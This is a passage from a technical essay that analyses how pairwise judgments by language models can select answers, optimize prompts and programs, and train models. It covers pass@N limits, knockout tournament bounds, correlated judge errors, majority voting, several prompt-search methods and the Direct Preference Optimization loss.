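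## What happens when an answer can only be right or wrong?

A scientific hypothesis can be more or less promising, but when an answer can only be right or wrong, every wrong answer scores zero. The best argument for using preferences on such tasks is that a judge could still rank the wrong answers, but this ranking may have little to do with finding a correct one.

### Choosing between two failures

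A judge can prefer one wrong answer to another. Suppose a proof checker rejects two attempts at a theorem. The first reduces the theorem to a simpler statement but makes a single mistake in proving it. The second assumes the theorem in its third line. A judge could prefer the first, and a generator that starts from it has only one step to repair. Karlekar and colleagues make this case for preferences, arguing that comparisons "still provide useful signal on improvement directions".

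The benefit would be a higher chance of success on the next attempt. If the generator has a 2% chance of success from scratch, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of producing at least one correct proof. If a well-chosen starting point raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the chance over 16 attempts rises to 56%. The judge doesn't need to recognise a correct proof, because the checker does that.

Binary correctness doesn't define how close a wrong answer is to a right one. One failure is closer than another only if the generator is more likely to reach a correct answer from it, and the judge can't observe that. It has to rely on the quality of the reasoning, or on style. These may be good guides for proofs and programs, where a later attempt can keep the sound parts. They can also mislead, since a polished argument for a hopeless approach may be further from a solution than a clumsy start on the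 right one. Researchers could test this by having a generator continue many times from each of two failures and checking whether the one the judge preferred leads to more successes. Karlekar and colleagues report only whether their whole search worked.

### Most comparisons say nothing about correctness

When the search has to return one answer, only verdicts on mixed pairs can improve the result. If c of N candidates are correct, the number of mixed pairs is:

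c × (N − c), out of N(N − 1)/2 pairs in total

If one of 16 candidates is correct, only 15 of the 120 possible pairs contain both a correct and an incorrect answer. If eight are correct, 64 pairs do. Comparisons are therefore least informative about correctness when correct answers are rare, which is when that information would be most useful to a search.

Verdicts between two wrong answers can also distort a ranking. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. A is correct, B and C are wrong, and the model produces them 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, respectively. The judge prefers A to B in 60% of comparisons and A to C in 60%, so it does better than chance when comparing a right answer with a wrong one. But it prefers B to C in 90%. Against an opponent drawn at random from the model's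 outputs, A wins 58% of the time and B wins 72%, so ranking by average win rate puts B first.

The Bradley–Terry model would make the same mistake if every pair of candidates were compared equally often, because it would then rank candidates by total wins. B comes first because it looks much better than C, but that has no bearing on whether B is right.

In one programming problem from Singh and colleagues' V1 experiments, only one of 16 solutions was correct. When the model scored each solution separately, it gave the correct one 8 out of 10 and a wrong one 10 out of 10. The correct solution won every match when the model compared solutions in pairs.

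### The pass@N ceiling

Selection can't do better than pass@N, the chance that the pool contains a correct answer. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, then:

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample independently has a 2% chance of being correct (p = 0.02), the chance that at least one is correct is 28% with 16 samples and 73% with 64. Reaching 90% takes 114 samples. A perfect judge would select a correct answer at these rates, and a real judge does so less often.

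The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 2% on a benchmark might have a 2% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve the same 2% of problems and never solve the rest. More samples would help a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much a perfect judge could improve on majority voting for three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. Each model answered every question 16 times. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7%. A judge that picked a correct answer whenever there was one would therefore have added 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 answers was correct.

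Selection helps most on problems where the model gives a mix of right and wrong answers. Singh and colleagues divided programming problems from LiveCodeBench by difficulty. On the hard ones, 40.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's solutions were correct, and choosing among 16 solutions by comparison raised accuracy to 63.9%. On the easy ones, 99.3% of solutions were already correct.

A search that generates new candidates can exceed the pass@N of its first batch. Its ceiling is the chance that at least one of all its candidates is correct, so comparisons can raise the ceiling if they lead the generator to better starting points. Singh and colleagues tried this on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. They had a model repeatedly combine its own solutions, and after every two rounds they used comparisons to keep the best eight of 16. Accuracy rose to 90% early on and ended at 93.3%. Combining solutions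 without comparisons reached about the same accuracy but took longer.

### A guarantee for knockout tournaments

Chen and colleagues proved that a knockout tournament can make the chance of failure as small as desired if the judge meets certain conditions. The model writes N candidates, and the program pairs them at random. The judge compares each pair K times, the candidate with more votes advances, and ties are broken by a coin flip. The probability of returning a wrong answer is then at most:

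(1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

Here p_gen is the chance that one sample is correct. When a pair has one correct and one incorrect candidate, the judge chooses the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which must be above 0.5. N candidates need ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds, which is log₂ N rounded up to a whole number, so 16 candidates need four.

The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct candidate. The second bounds the chance that the tournament eliminates every correct candidate when the pool contains at least one. If a correct candidate meets another correct one, a correct one advances whichever wins. If it meets an incorrect one, the majority of K votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding this risk over the rounds gives the second term. Matches between two incorrect candidates don't affect the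 bound, so a knockout avoids the problem in the example with A, B and C.

The table uses p_gen = 0.2, N = 16 and two values for the judge's accuracy. The two accuracies are Llama 3.3 70B's averages on Web of Lies (0.85) and Geometric (0.59) in the Prompt Duel Optimizer experiments.

| Accuracy on mixed pairs | Votes per match | Total model calls | Failure probability at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
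| 0.85 | 16 | 256 | 0.11 |
| 0.59 | 16 | 256 | No useful limit |
| 0.59 | 242 | 3,646 | 0.11 |

The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the judge's advantage over guessing, so a judge with an advantage of 0.09 needs about 15 times as many votes as one with an advantage of 0.35.

The bound is cautious. An exact calculation for the first and third rows gives a failure probability below 0.04, almost all of it from pools with no correct candidate. Adding candidates can also be cheaper than adding votes. Chen and colleagues show that if a fraction p of the candidates in one round is correct, the expected fraction in the next round is at least:

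p + (2p_comp − 1)(p − p²)

This version uses one vote per match. With p_comp = 0.85, the fraction rises from 0.20 to 0.31, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.80 over four rounds. Starting with 64 candidates adds two rounds and raises the final fraction to 0.97, with only 127 calls. With p_comp = 0.59, the final fraction is 0.33 with 16 candidates and 0.41 with 64, so a weak judge improves on a random choice, but not by much.

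### Why more votes can make selection worse

The guarantee depends on two strong assumptions. The value of p_comp applies to a single problem, and the judge has to beat guessing on every mixed pair that could arise in that problem. Chen and colleagues call this requirement "somewhat restricted and non-robust". The votes must also be independent, so that a wrong vote doesn't make the next one more likely to be wrong. A judge's average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that either assumption holds.

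Suppose a judge always chooses correctly on 80% of problems, but only 25% of the time on the rest. With one vote per pair, it gets 85% of mixed pairs right on average. With many votes per pair, the majority picks the correct answer for 80% of problems and the wrong answer for the other 20%, so accuracy falls to 80%.

When the judge usually prefers wrong answers to a problem, a knockout tournament does worse than a random choice because each round tends to lower the share of correct answers. If 20% of 16 candidates are correct, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time, but four rounds with one vote per comparison reduce that to about 2%.

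Real judges are closer to this example than to the theorem's assumptions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated when one model votes repeatedly on the same pairs. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the votes on a pair are always all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, a set of pairs that includes deceptively polished answers, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 and about 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. The study closely predicted the accuracy of majority votes by assuming that each pair has its own chance of a correct verdict. Predictions that treated all votes as independent were typically off by eight or nine percentage points.

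A standard formula converts K votes with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.95, 16 votes give as much information as 1.05 independent votes, and no number of extra votes would raise this above 1.06. Nearly all of the 242 votes in the table would be wasted. In tests where Chen and colleagues set the judge to give nearly the same response each time, they similarly found that two votes, one for each order of the candidates, worked about as well as more.

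Using different models as judges reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

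Chen and colleagues also tested a mixture of two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, for both writing and judging. A mixture can help when the models are good at different problems. Suppose one model judges a problem with 70% accuracy and the other guesses at random. Their average accuracy is 60%, which still satisfies the theorem but requires four times as many votes as the better model would need alone. If the other model were right only 20% of the time, the average would be 45%, and the mixture would fail on a problem that the better model could have handled alone.

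On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the mixture's accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. The researchers then selected the questions where the mixture sometimes answered correctly and seemed to judge better than chance. In new runs on those questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. The theory therefore describes some questions well, but many others don't meet its conditions, and someone without labels can't tell which questions do.

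The league, another method from Chen and colleagues, ranks candidates by average win rate against several opponents. It can still rank the correct answer first when the judge is consistently wrong about one pair. If the judge usually prefers wrong answer B to correct answer A, a knockout with many votes eliminates A as soon as the two meet. In a league, A can still finish first by beating the other candidates. But the league also counts verdicts between wrong answers, which is how B finished ahead of A in the earlier example. In practice, the two methods had similar accuracy, and four or five opponents per candidate worked about as well as a full round-robin among 16.

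### How much of the MathBench gain was selection?

Duel-Evolve's rise from 57% to 94% on MathBench may have come from selecting correct answers that were already among its first candidates, rather than from discovering answers the model couldn't otherwise find. Each question has four options, and the first generation contains 12 candidates. If the model has a 20% chance of choosing the correct letter on each try, the first generation includes it 93% of the time. With a 10% chance, the figure is 72%. Random guessing would include the correct letter 97% of the time.

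After ten generations, or about 120 candidates, even a letter with a 2% chance per attempt would have appeared in 91% of pools. For most questions, then, the correct answer probably came up by chance, and the search only had to select it. This is an inference from the design, since Karlekar and colleagues didn't report when the correct letter first appeared in each pool.

Ranking alone doesn't explain the gain, because Best-of-N did no better than a majority vote. But the generator in Duel-Evolve also selects among answers when it rechecks those of its parents, so it may have returned a correct letter that was already in the pool.

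A candidate with the correct letter but a faulty argument counts as correct, even though a judge looking for convincing reasoning has good reason to rank it low. The search might therefore improve the arguments while choosing a letter, but accuracy measures only the letter.

Programming problems are a better test of discovery because a correct program is much less likely to appear by chance. Researchers could separate discovery from selection on either kind of problem by recording when a correct candidate first enters the pool and when it first reaches the top of the ranking.

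### Majority voting

The simplest alternative to a judge is to return the most common answer. Voting needs nothing beyond the samples, and with enough of them it picks the correct answer if that answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If a wrong answer is more likely, more samples make the result worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote picks the correct answer falls to zero.

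*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that when most of a model's answers to a problem were correct, voting picked a correct one more than 99% of the time. A trained verifier didn't improve on that, but it did help when correct answers were in the minority. In those cases, it picked a correct answer 92.9% of the time in Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, but only 38.3% of the time on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. This difference fits the pattern that judges do best when answers are easy to check.

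A judge has to be quite accurate to improve on a good vote, because it can also overturn correct answers. Ma and Zhang call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. The change in accuracy is:

(rescues − regressions) / number of questions

In the experiment, the vote was right on about 78 questions in 100, and on another nine it was wrong but the correct answer was available. Suppose a judge compares the vote's answer with one rival on each question, and on those nine the rival is the correct answer. If every question has a rival, the judge needs about 89% accuracy on mixed pairs (one correct answer and one wrong) to match the vote. If only half of the questions the vote got right have a rival, it needs about 81%. These figures are rough because the judge's accuracy probably differs between questions the vote got right and those it got wrong.

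Ma and Zhang tested ways to override the vote without comparisons. They changed an answer only if at least five of eight new responses agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and running them worked better, correcting 2.8 wrong answers per 100 cases while making 0.7 correct answers wrong. Requiring six programs to agree still corrected 2.6 per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. A more accurate model corrected up to nine answers per 100, but combining it with the weakest model was less accurate than taking a vote among eight responses from the better model alone.

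Comparisons can still beat voting when the judge is good enough. On GPQA, Chen and colleagues' mixture did better with a knockout among eight candidates than with a vote among 64, and the knockout used 40 calls instead of 64. But the knockout had no consistent advantage for Llama alone. Voting is therefore a sensible first choice for short answers that a program can match, and a judge makes more sense when there is reason to suspect the most common answer is wrong.

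Voting can also work for some programs. *Functional majority voting* runs every candidate on the same inputs and groups programs that produce the same outputs. It needs test inputs but not the correct outputs. Functional majority voting can't handle essays or informal proofs, because they have no outputs to compare.

### Sampling until a checker passes

If a reliable checker is available, the simplest method is to keep sampling until a candidate passes. This reaches the pass@N ceiling because the checker never rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one. At a 2% success rate, it takes 50 samples on average. A preference judge can't improve the selection, so it can only help by getting the generator to write better attempts.

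That help is worthwhile only if it saves more compute than it uses. Suppose choosing a parent by comparison raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%. The search then needs 25 samples on average instead of 50, so the comparisons and longer prompts must use less compute than the 25 samples saved. Plain sampling is hard to beat when each attempt takes little compute. Comparisons become more attractive when each attempt takes a lot of compute or the success rate is so low that sampling would take thousands of attempts.

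If a weak checker accepts many wrong programs, more sampling also produces more wrong programs that pass. A judge can then compare the programs that pass, as Duel-Evolve's judge does when public tests don't distinguish between two programs.

### Training on practice problems

Instead of selecting among a model's answers, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, make the model more likely to produce a correct one. Their method, which the ICML 2026 conference lists as *Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play*, trains on practice problems related to the one it has to solve. It uses two sets of adjustable weights on top of the same model, Qwen3-8B:

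1. A proposer reads the target problem and writes a practice problem with its own solution program.
2. Running that program on test inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. A solver attempts the practice problem and earns a reward of 1 for passing every test, or 0 otherwise.
4. The proposer earns the most when the solver succeeds half the time, and nothing when it always succeeds or always fails.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both, and after several rounds the solver attempts the target.

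For example, one target problem is to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor it can share with a group of a given size. A practice problem is to find the largest integer that divides at least a certain number of elements. Even if the target problem has no reliable checker, each practice problem has one because its tests come from its own solution.

Yoshiyama and colleagues tested the method on LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved on some attempts but on fewer than 70% of them. The method raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points without any checker for the target problem. Functional majority voting did slightly better than self-play when the correct program was the most common one, but self-play did better when it was the second most common. When the correct program ranked third or lower, voting couldn't select it, but self-play still solved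 some problems.

The gains disappeared on problems where the original model succeeded 10% of the time or less. With a strong checker, plain sampling did slightly better on those problems because it could find the rare correct program. Self-play also requires retraining the model for every problem, and it needs a domain where a program can generate and check practice problems. It suits valuable programming problems that the model solves sometimes but not reliably. The experiments didn't include a pairwise judge, so they can't show whether self-play or pairwise judging would do better on the same problems.

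### Reading the model's own confidence

In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) choose an answer without a judge, using the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes. The model is confident when one token has nearly all the probability and unsure when several are plausible.

Choosing a model's highest-confidence answer works badly on hard problems. On programming problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, its wrong solutions had slightly higher confidence on average than its correct ones. On the HMMT mathematics competition, choosing among GPT-OSS-20B's answers by average confidence gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for choosing at random.

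Kong and colleagues instead look for answers that begin uncertainly and end confidently:

score = final confidence − 3 × initial confidence

One scoring method averages the model's confidence over windows at the start and end of its reasoning, usually 20% of the reasoning's length, and skips the first few tokens. The proposed explanation is that a model that commits to one approach immediately may have missed better ones. With 64 candidates, one version of the score raised GPT-OSS-20B's HMMT accuracy to 80.7%. Another raised GPT-OSS-120B's LiveCodeBench accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7%. The gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, and the score made almost no difference on easy ones.

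On hard problems, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one about 61% or 62% of the time. This mixed-pair accuracy is close to the weak judge's 59% in the knockout example. Scoring the same answer again gives the same result, so repeated scoring can't improve the accuracy.

The method is inexpensive because it makes no extra calls once the candidates exist. It also works on code and other answers that are hard to match, but it requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It is a reasonable choice when judge calls are too expensive or the available judge is barely better than guessing. When a judge can spot errors reliably, comparisons can improve the result more.

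## Can comparisons alone improve a prompt or program used on many inputs?

The quality of a prompt used on thousands of questions is its accuracy over all of them, which can take any value from 0 to 1. A search can therefore improve the prompt gradually even when each answer is either right or wrong, and it can still find a better prompt if the judge is wrong about some questions.

The candidate in this kind of search is a prompt, a program or an agent, meaning a model together with the instructions, tools and code that direct it. For each comparison, the search runs two candidates on the same sampled input and shows the judge both outputs. It tries to estimate:

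μ(A, B) = P(the judge prefers A's output to B's on a random input)

The inputs don't need correct answers, so a log of users' questions would do.

A simple calculation shows how accurate the judge has to be. Suppose prompt A answers 70% of questions correctly and prompt B answers 60%. On 20% of questions only A is right, on 10% only B is right, and on the other 70% both are right or both are wrong. If the judge picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability m, A's lead in wins from those pairs is:

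(2m − 1) × (0.20 − 0.10)

With m = 0.89, the lead is 7.8 percentage points, and with m = 0.59 it is 1.8. Any m above 0.5 puts A ahead, given enough questions. Unlike another vote on the same pair of answers, each new question gives the judge a new chance to be right.

The remaining 70% of questions can undo this. The judge has to decide them by reasoning or style. If it slightly prefers B's style and chooses B in 52% of them, B gains 2.8 points. That isn't enough to change the order when m is 0.89, but it puts the worse prompt first when m is 0.59.

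### Keeping the winner

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest kind of search, which keeps one current best prompt. The search starts with a short instruction, such as to think step by step, and three questions without answers. One model reads the current prompt and the answers it produced, then writes a revised prompt. Another model answers the three questions with the revised prompt, and a judge compares the new answers with the old ones four times, in random order. The revision replaces the current prompt only if the new answers win. Each round takes only eight model calls.

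Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and judged the answers. After ten rounds, the resulting prompts averaged 66.9 on five benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for the step-by-step instruction. OPRO, the best of five methods that use correct answers, averaged 66.6. The preference search cost $0.15 per benchmark. The other methods cost $2.71 to $13.14, partly because several of them score prompts on a whole training set.

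The largest gain, from 89.7 to 97.2, was on Navigate, where the task is to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In one run on this task, the judge accepted five of ten revisions. The instruction in the prompt changed from thinking step by step to defining a starting position and updating it after every move.

Gains on the other four benchmarks ranged from 1.6 to 4.2 points. On mathematics, the prompt the search found scored 46.1, below the 47.5 of a standard prompt that has the model consider the relevant principles first. The search's prompt tells the model to use shortcuts, skip detailed explanations and guess if it gets stuck. With three questions, the judge probably had little chance to detect the harm such advice does.

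Three questions are a small sample for any comparison. In the example of prompts A and B, there is a 34% chance that three random questions include none that one prompt answers correctly and the other incorrectly, so about a third of verdicts would depend entirely on reasoning or style. A single wrong verdict can permanently discard the better prompt.

### Keeping a pool of prompts

The Prompt Duel Optimizer avoids this risk by keeping many prompts and comparing them repeatedly. For BIG-Bench Hard, Wu and colleagues had a model write 20 starting prompts from unlabelled examples. In each of 30 rounds, Double Thompson Sampling chose two prompts, and the judge compared their outputs 25 times, for a total of 750 comparisons. After rounds 10 and 20, the search dropped the ten lowest-ranked prompts and replaced them with ten variations on the top three. Some variations changed the wording or tone,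 and others added worked examples.

The judge's instructions depended on whether the prompts led to the same answer. If the answers differed, it picked the one it judged correct. If they were the same, it picked the better reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, answered the questions and judged the results.

The prompt that beat the most opponents was more accurate than the other label-free methods on 13 of 16 tasks, averaged over ten runs. Those methods were no prompt, two standard reasoning prompts and Xiang and colleagues' method. The lead was one percentage point or less on at least five of the 13 tasks. The larger leads were on tasks where the judge was reliable, as the table shows.

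| Task | Best other label-free method | Prompt Duel Optimizer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking-7 | 54.3% | 64.1% |
| Web of Lies | 86.1% | 94.2% |
| Tracking-5 | 72.5% | 79.6% |
| Geometric | 65.0% | 59.8% |

On Geometric, where Llama was a poor judge, the simpler search did better.

To measure how much the judge's mistakes reduced accuracy, Wu and colleagues used labels for the last step only. From the same pools, they chose the prompt with the highest accuracy on labelled development questions, as a stand-in for an oracle judge. Accuracy on Geometric rose from 59.8% to 71.2%, so the search had produced a good prompt for this task, but the judge had not ranked it first. On most of the other tasks, choosing with labels added less than four points. When labels were used for this final choice, the method also had the highest accuracy on nine of 16 tasks in a comparison with three methods that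 use labels throughout.

Adding variations of the judge's favourite prompts also helped. Compared with keeping the original 20 prompts throughout, it raised accuracy from 91.9% to 97.9% on Web of Lies and from 61.1% to 67.2% on Geometric. Eight of the 16 tasks showed a statistically significant gain, though only the gains on Web of Lies and Geometric would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 16 tasks. Wu and colleagues didn't test variations of randomly chosen prompts, so the experiment can't show how much it helped to start from the judge's favourites.

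On Web of Lies, a prompt that gives general advice about logical deduction reached 85.2% accuracy, while one that takes the model through two complete chains of accusations reached 100%. This suggests that worked examples help more than general advice on this task.

Wu and colleagues also found that verdicts on reasoning were noisier than verdicts on answers, which is the danger in the example of A and B. They tried counting a win on reasoning as 0.7 for the winner and 0.3 for the loser, instead of 1 and 0. On tasks where these verdicts were unreliable, this often brought a better prompt to the top sooner.

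### Revising the loser

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) takes the opposite approach and rewrites the losing prompt. It picks two prompts at random from a pool and shows a judge their outputs but not the prompts. The judge picks a winner and explains what was wrong with the other outputs. A model then uses this feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. The losing outputs give the judge more to criticise, and the revised prompt can still turn out better than the winner.

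Singhal and colleagues tested 15 rounds of this on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks. GPT-4o answered the questions, and the stronger GPT-5 judged the outputs and rewrote the prompts. In the version with labels, GPT-5 was given the expected answer beside each of up to 50 responses, while in the version without labels it had to determine which responses were correct.

| Method | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
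| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without examples | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o with three worked examples | 82.9% |
| PrefPO without labels | 83.9% |
| GEPA | 87.0% |
| MIPROv2, which also uses labels | 87.3% |
| PrefPO with labels | 87.5% |

Labels made little difference to PrefPO's accuracy on six of nine tasks. On the other three, removing them lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points. The largest drop was on Disambiguation, in which the model decides whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-5 answered only 72% of those questions correctly. On two tasks that GPT-5 could solve almost perfectly, PrefPO did about as well without labels as with them. This is what one would expect if the judge has to solve the problem again. But GPT-5 did no better on a task about causes than on Disambiguation, and labels made no difference there.

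Singhal and colleagues also measured each step separately on Disambiguation. Without labels, the judge chose the more accurate prompt 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct, and more examples didn't help. Fewer than half of the revisions improved on the prompt they replaced, and the average revision lowered accuracy by about three to five points. With labels and 50 examples, the judge was right 90% of the time and the average revision raised accuracy by 10.7 points.

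Even so, the search without labels returned a Disambiguation prompt with 67.7% accuracy, up from GPT-4o's original 54.8%. The comparisons probably didn't cause this gain. One of the two starting prompts already told the model to think step by step, and Singhal and colleagues chose the final prompt by its accuracy on about 100 labelled validation questions, a step that can find a good prompt in the pool even if the judge chose at random. This experiment therefore tests unlabelled feedback combined with labelled selection. Xiang and colleagues instead return the last prompt to win, and Wu and colleagues return the one with the best record of wins, so neither method needs labels to choose its final prompt.

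PrefPO did much better on IFEval-Hard, a set of 148 requests with explicit requirements, such as a minimum length or a banned word. When given those requirements, the judge chose the better prompt 82% of the time, and the average revision raised the pass rate by 13.6 points. After the search, GPT-4o met every requirement in all 20 attempts on 82.4% of the requests, compared with 84.5% for TextGrad, a method based on written criticism. But each prompt in this test serves only one request, and the final version was selected using the benchmark's automatic checks.

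The choice of model mattered more for writing the revisions than for judging them on these requests. Starting with GPT-4o in both roles, switching the writer to GPT-5 raised the success rate by 11.5 points, while switching only the judge raised it by 6.1 points.

Each revision in a search can also draw on all the earlier verdicts, so that it depends less on any single one. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) does this for an agent's harness, the instructions and code around the model. Each round runs one new version and compares it with the previous one.

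### Deciding whether a changed agent replaces its parent

Liu and colleagues added comparisons to existing search systems. One of these, GEPA, normally keeps a new prompt only if it scores higher than its parent on a small batch of examples. They describe replacing that score with a *pairwise validator*, a model that sees both prompts' outputs on each of three examples and picks the better one. GEPA then keeps the new prompt if it wins at least as many of the three comparisons as its parent.

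Liu and colleagues tested several variants. In Direct, the judge sees only the input and the two outputs. Two others also show the judge three examples, one with their scores and one without. Adaptive Focus tells the judge to compare final answers, to compare answers and reasoning, or to weigh everything together. Every ten rounds, another model call reviews recent verdicts and chooses the next instruction. All four variants still use scores on a labelled validation set to choose which prompt to revise next. Soft Elo and the simpler Plain Elo use Elo ratings instead, and Liu and colleagues describe them as fully reward-free.

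However, an appendix places the validator after GEPA's own check on the batch, so a child goes on to the next stage only if its score improved and the judge accepted it. If the experiments ran this way, the prompt searches still used the reward at this step, and even Soft Elo used correct answers to filter its candidates.

### Six variants against one baseline

Liu and colleagues ran GEPA with five configurations of open models on four tasks, for 20 combinations in all. The tasks were answering questions from several documents (HotpotQA), checking claims (HoVer), following instructions (IFBench) and protecting private information (PUPA). They report that their method matched or beat GEPA with full rewards in all 20 combinations, but they count the best of six variants for each one. If the six variants and GEPA were equally good and differed only by chance, the best variant would beat GEPA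 in about 17 combinations. Someone using the method would have to choose one variant in advance, and no single variant won in every combination.

| Method | Labels used to choose parents | Rows at or above GEPA | Average over 20 rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA with full rewards | Yes | | 71.2 |
| Adaptive Focus | Yes | 17 | 74.4 |
| Examples with scores | Yes | 14 | 74.3 |
| Direct | Yes | 12 | 71.4 |
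| Examples without scores | Yes | 8 | 70.0 |
| Plain Elo | No | 13 | 72.0 |
| Soft Elo | No | 13 | 71.8 |

The two variants with the clearest gains both use labels to choose parents. Soft Elo and Plain Elo did about as well as GEPA on average, which would still be useful for a method that needs no labels. But their results varied widely between rows. With Qwen3-8B, Soft Elo raised accuracy on HoVer from 50.0% to 60.0% and lowered it on HotpotQA from 77.0% to 59.3%.

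The HotpotQA loss recurred in a separate test with three random seeds and four step sizes for the Elo updates, where all 12 results were below GEPA's 77.0%. Using other judges didn't fix the problem. Direct, which gives the judge the same information but chooses parents by validation score, reached 77.2%, so the loss probably came from choosing parents by Elo rating. However, Soft Elo beat GEPA on HotpotQA with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

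Most of the other differences are hard to interpret because the test sets had only 30 or 50 examples. On 50 questions, an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of about six points. The mathematics tests had only 15 and 30 problems. The most striking mathematics result, a rise from 40% to 60% with three of the variants, means three more problems solved. On the other mathematics test, Soft Elo solved three fewer problems than GEPA with the same model.

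Liu and colleagues also used labels to choose the final version of every variant, with a validation set they deliberately made smaller than usual to represent tasks where labels are expensive. With a small set, GEPA can more easily choose prompts that happen to suit those few examples, so it might do better in its usual setting. The new methods also used more model calls than GEPA, about 1.7 times as many for the variants that choose parents by validation score and about 2.4 times as many for the Elo variants.

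A prompt is more useful if it keeps working after a change of model. Liu and colleagues ran four prompts evolved with Qwen3-8B on three other model configurations each. The transferred prompt did worse than one GEPA had developed for the new model in seven of the 12 cases, and better in four. The results ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of almost 42.

### Improving programs

Liu and colleagues also tested the validator in two systems that evolve programs, ADRS and ShinkaEvolve. Code can score every task in this experiment, so the results show what a search loses by not using that score. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as both programmer and judge. Higher is better throughout.

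| Task and system | Full reward | Judge's separate scores | Comparisons only | Comparisons and full reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle packing, ADRS | 1.92 | 1.87 | 1.94 | 2.25 |
| Signal processing, ADRS | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Transaction scheduling, ADRS | 3,937 | 3,322 | 3,663 | 3,922 |
| Circle packing, ShinkaEvolve | 1.79 | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.26 |
| Prime counting, ShinkaEvolve | 99.70 | 99.72 | 99.75 | 99.78 |

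Liu and colleagues repeated all five tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Across the ten results, comparisons alone beat the full reward four times and lost six times. The largest relative losses were 7% and 14%, both on transaction scheduling. Comparisons beat the judge's separate scores in eight of the ten results, which supports asking the judge for comparisons rather than scores when no program can supply a score.

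The best results on circle packing came from using the full evaluator to choose which programs to build on and the judge to decide whether to accept each new one. This combination beat the full reward in all four tests, by 0.20 to 0.47. The judge may have rejected changes that raised the score slightly but left a program harder to improve, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

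## Can the same comparisons train the model itself?

A search leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it has to start again for every new problem. Training on comparisons can change the weights so that the model gives better answers without a search or a judge. But the same weights have to work for many different inputs, and comparisons have a limitation here that doesn't arise when choosing one answer to one problem.

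### From a verdict to new weights

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every answer y to a prompt x, and training changes these probabilities. The older method, which follows Christiano and colleagues, fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that skips the reward model.

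They start from the usual goal, a high average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. For any reward r, the best possible model is:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

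Every trained model therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a winner w and a loser l, this leaves a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)))

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the implied chance that w beats l is 50%. With β = 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's raises this chance only to 53%. Reaching 90% requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, small changes per token can produce this growth. For two answers of 200 tokens each, it is enough to raise the probability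 of each token in the winner, and lower that of each token in the loser, by 5% or 6%.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is largest when the implied rewards rank the loser above the winner, and Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. The loss needs only a winner and a loser for each prompt, so either a person or a language model can judge the pairs.

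### The model as its own judge

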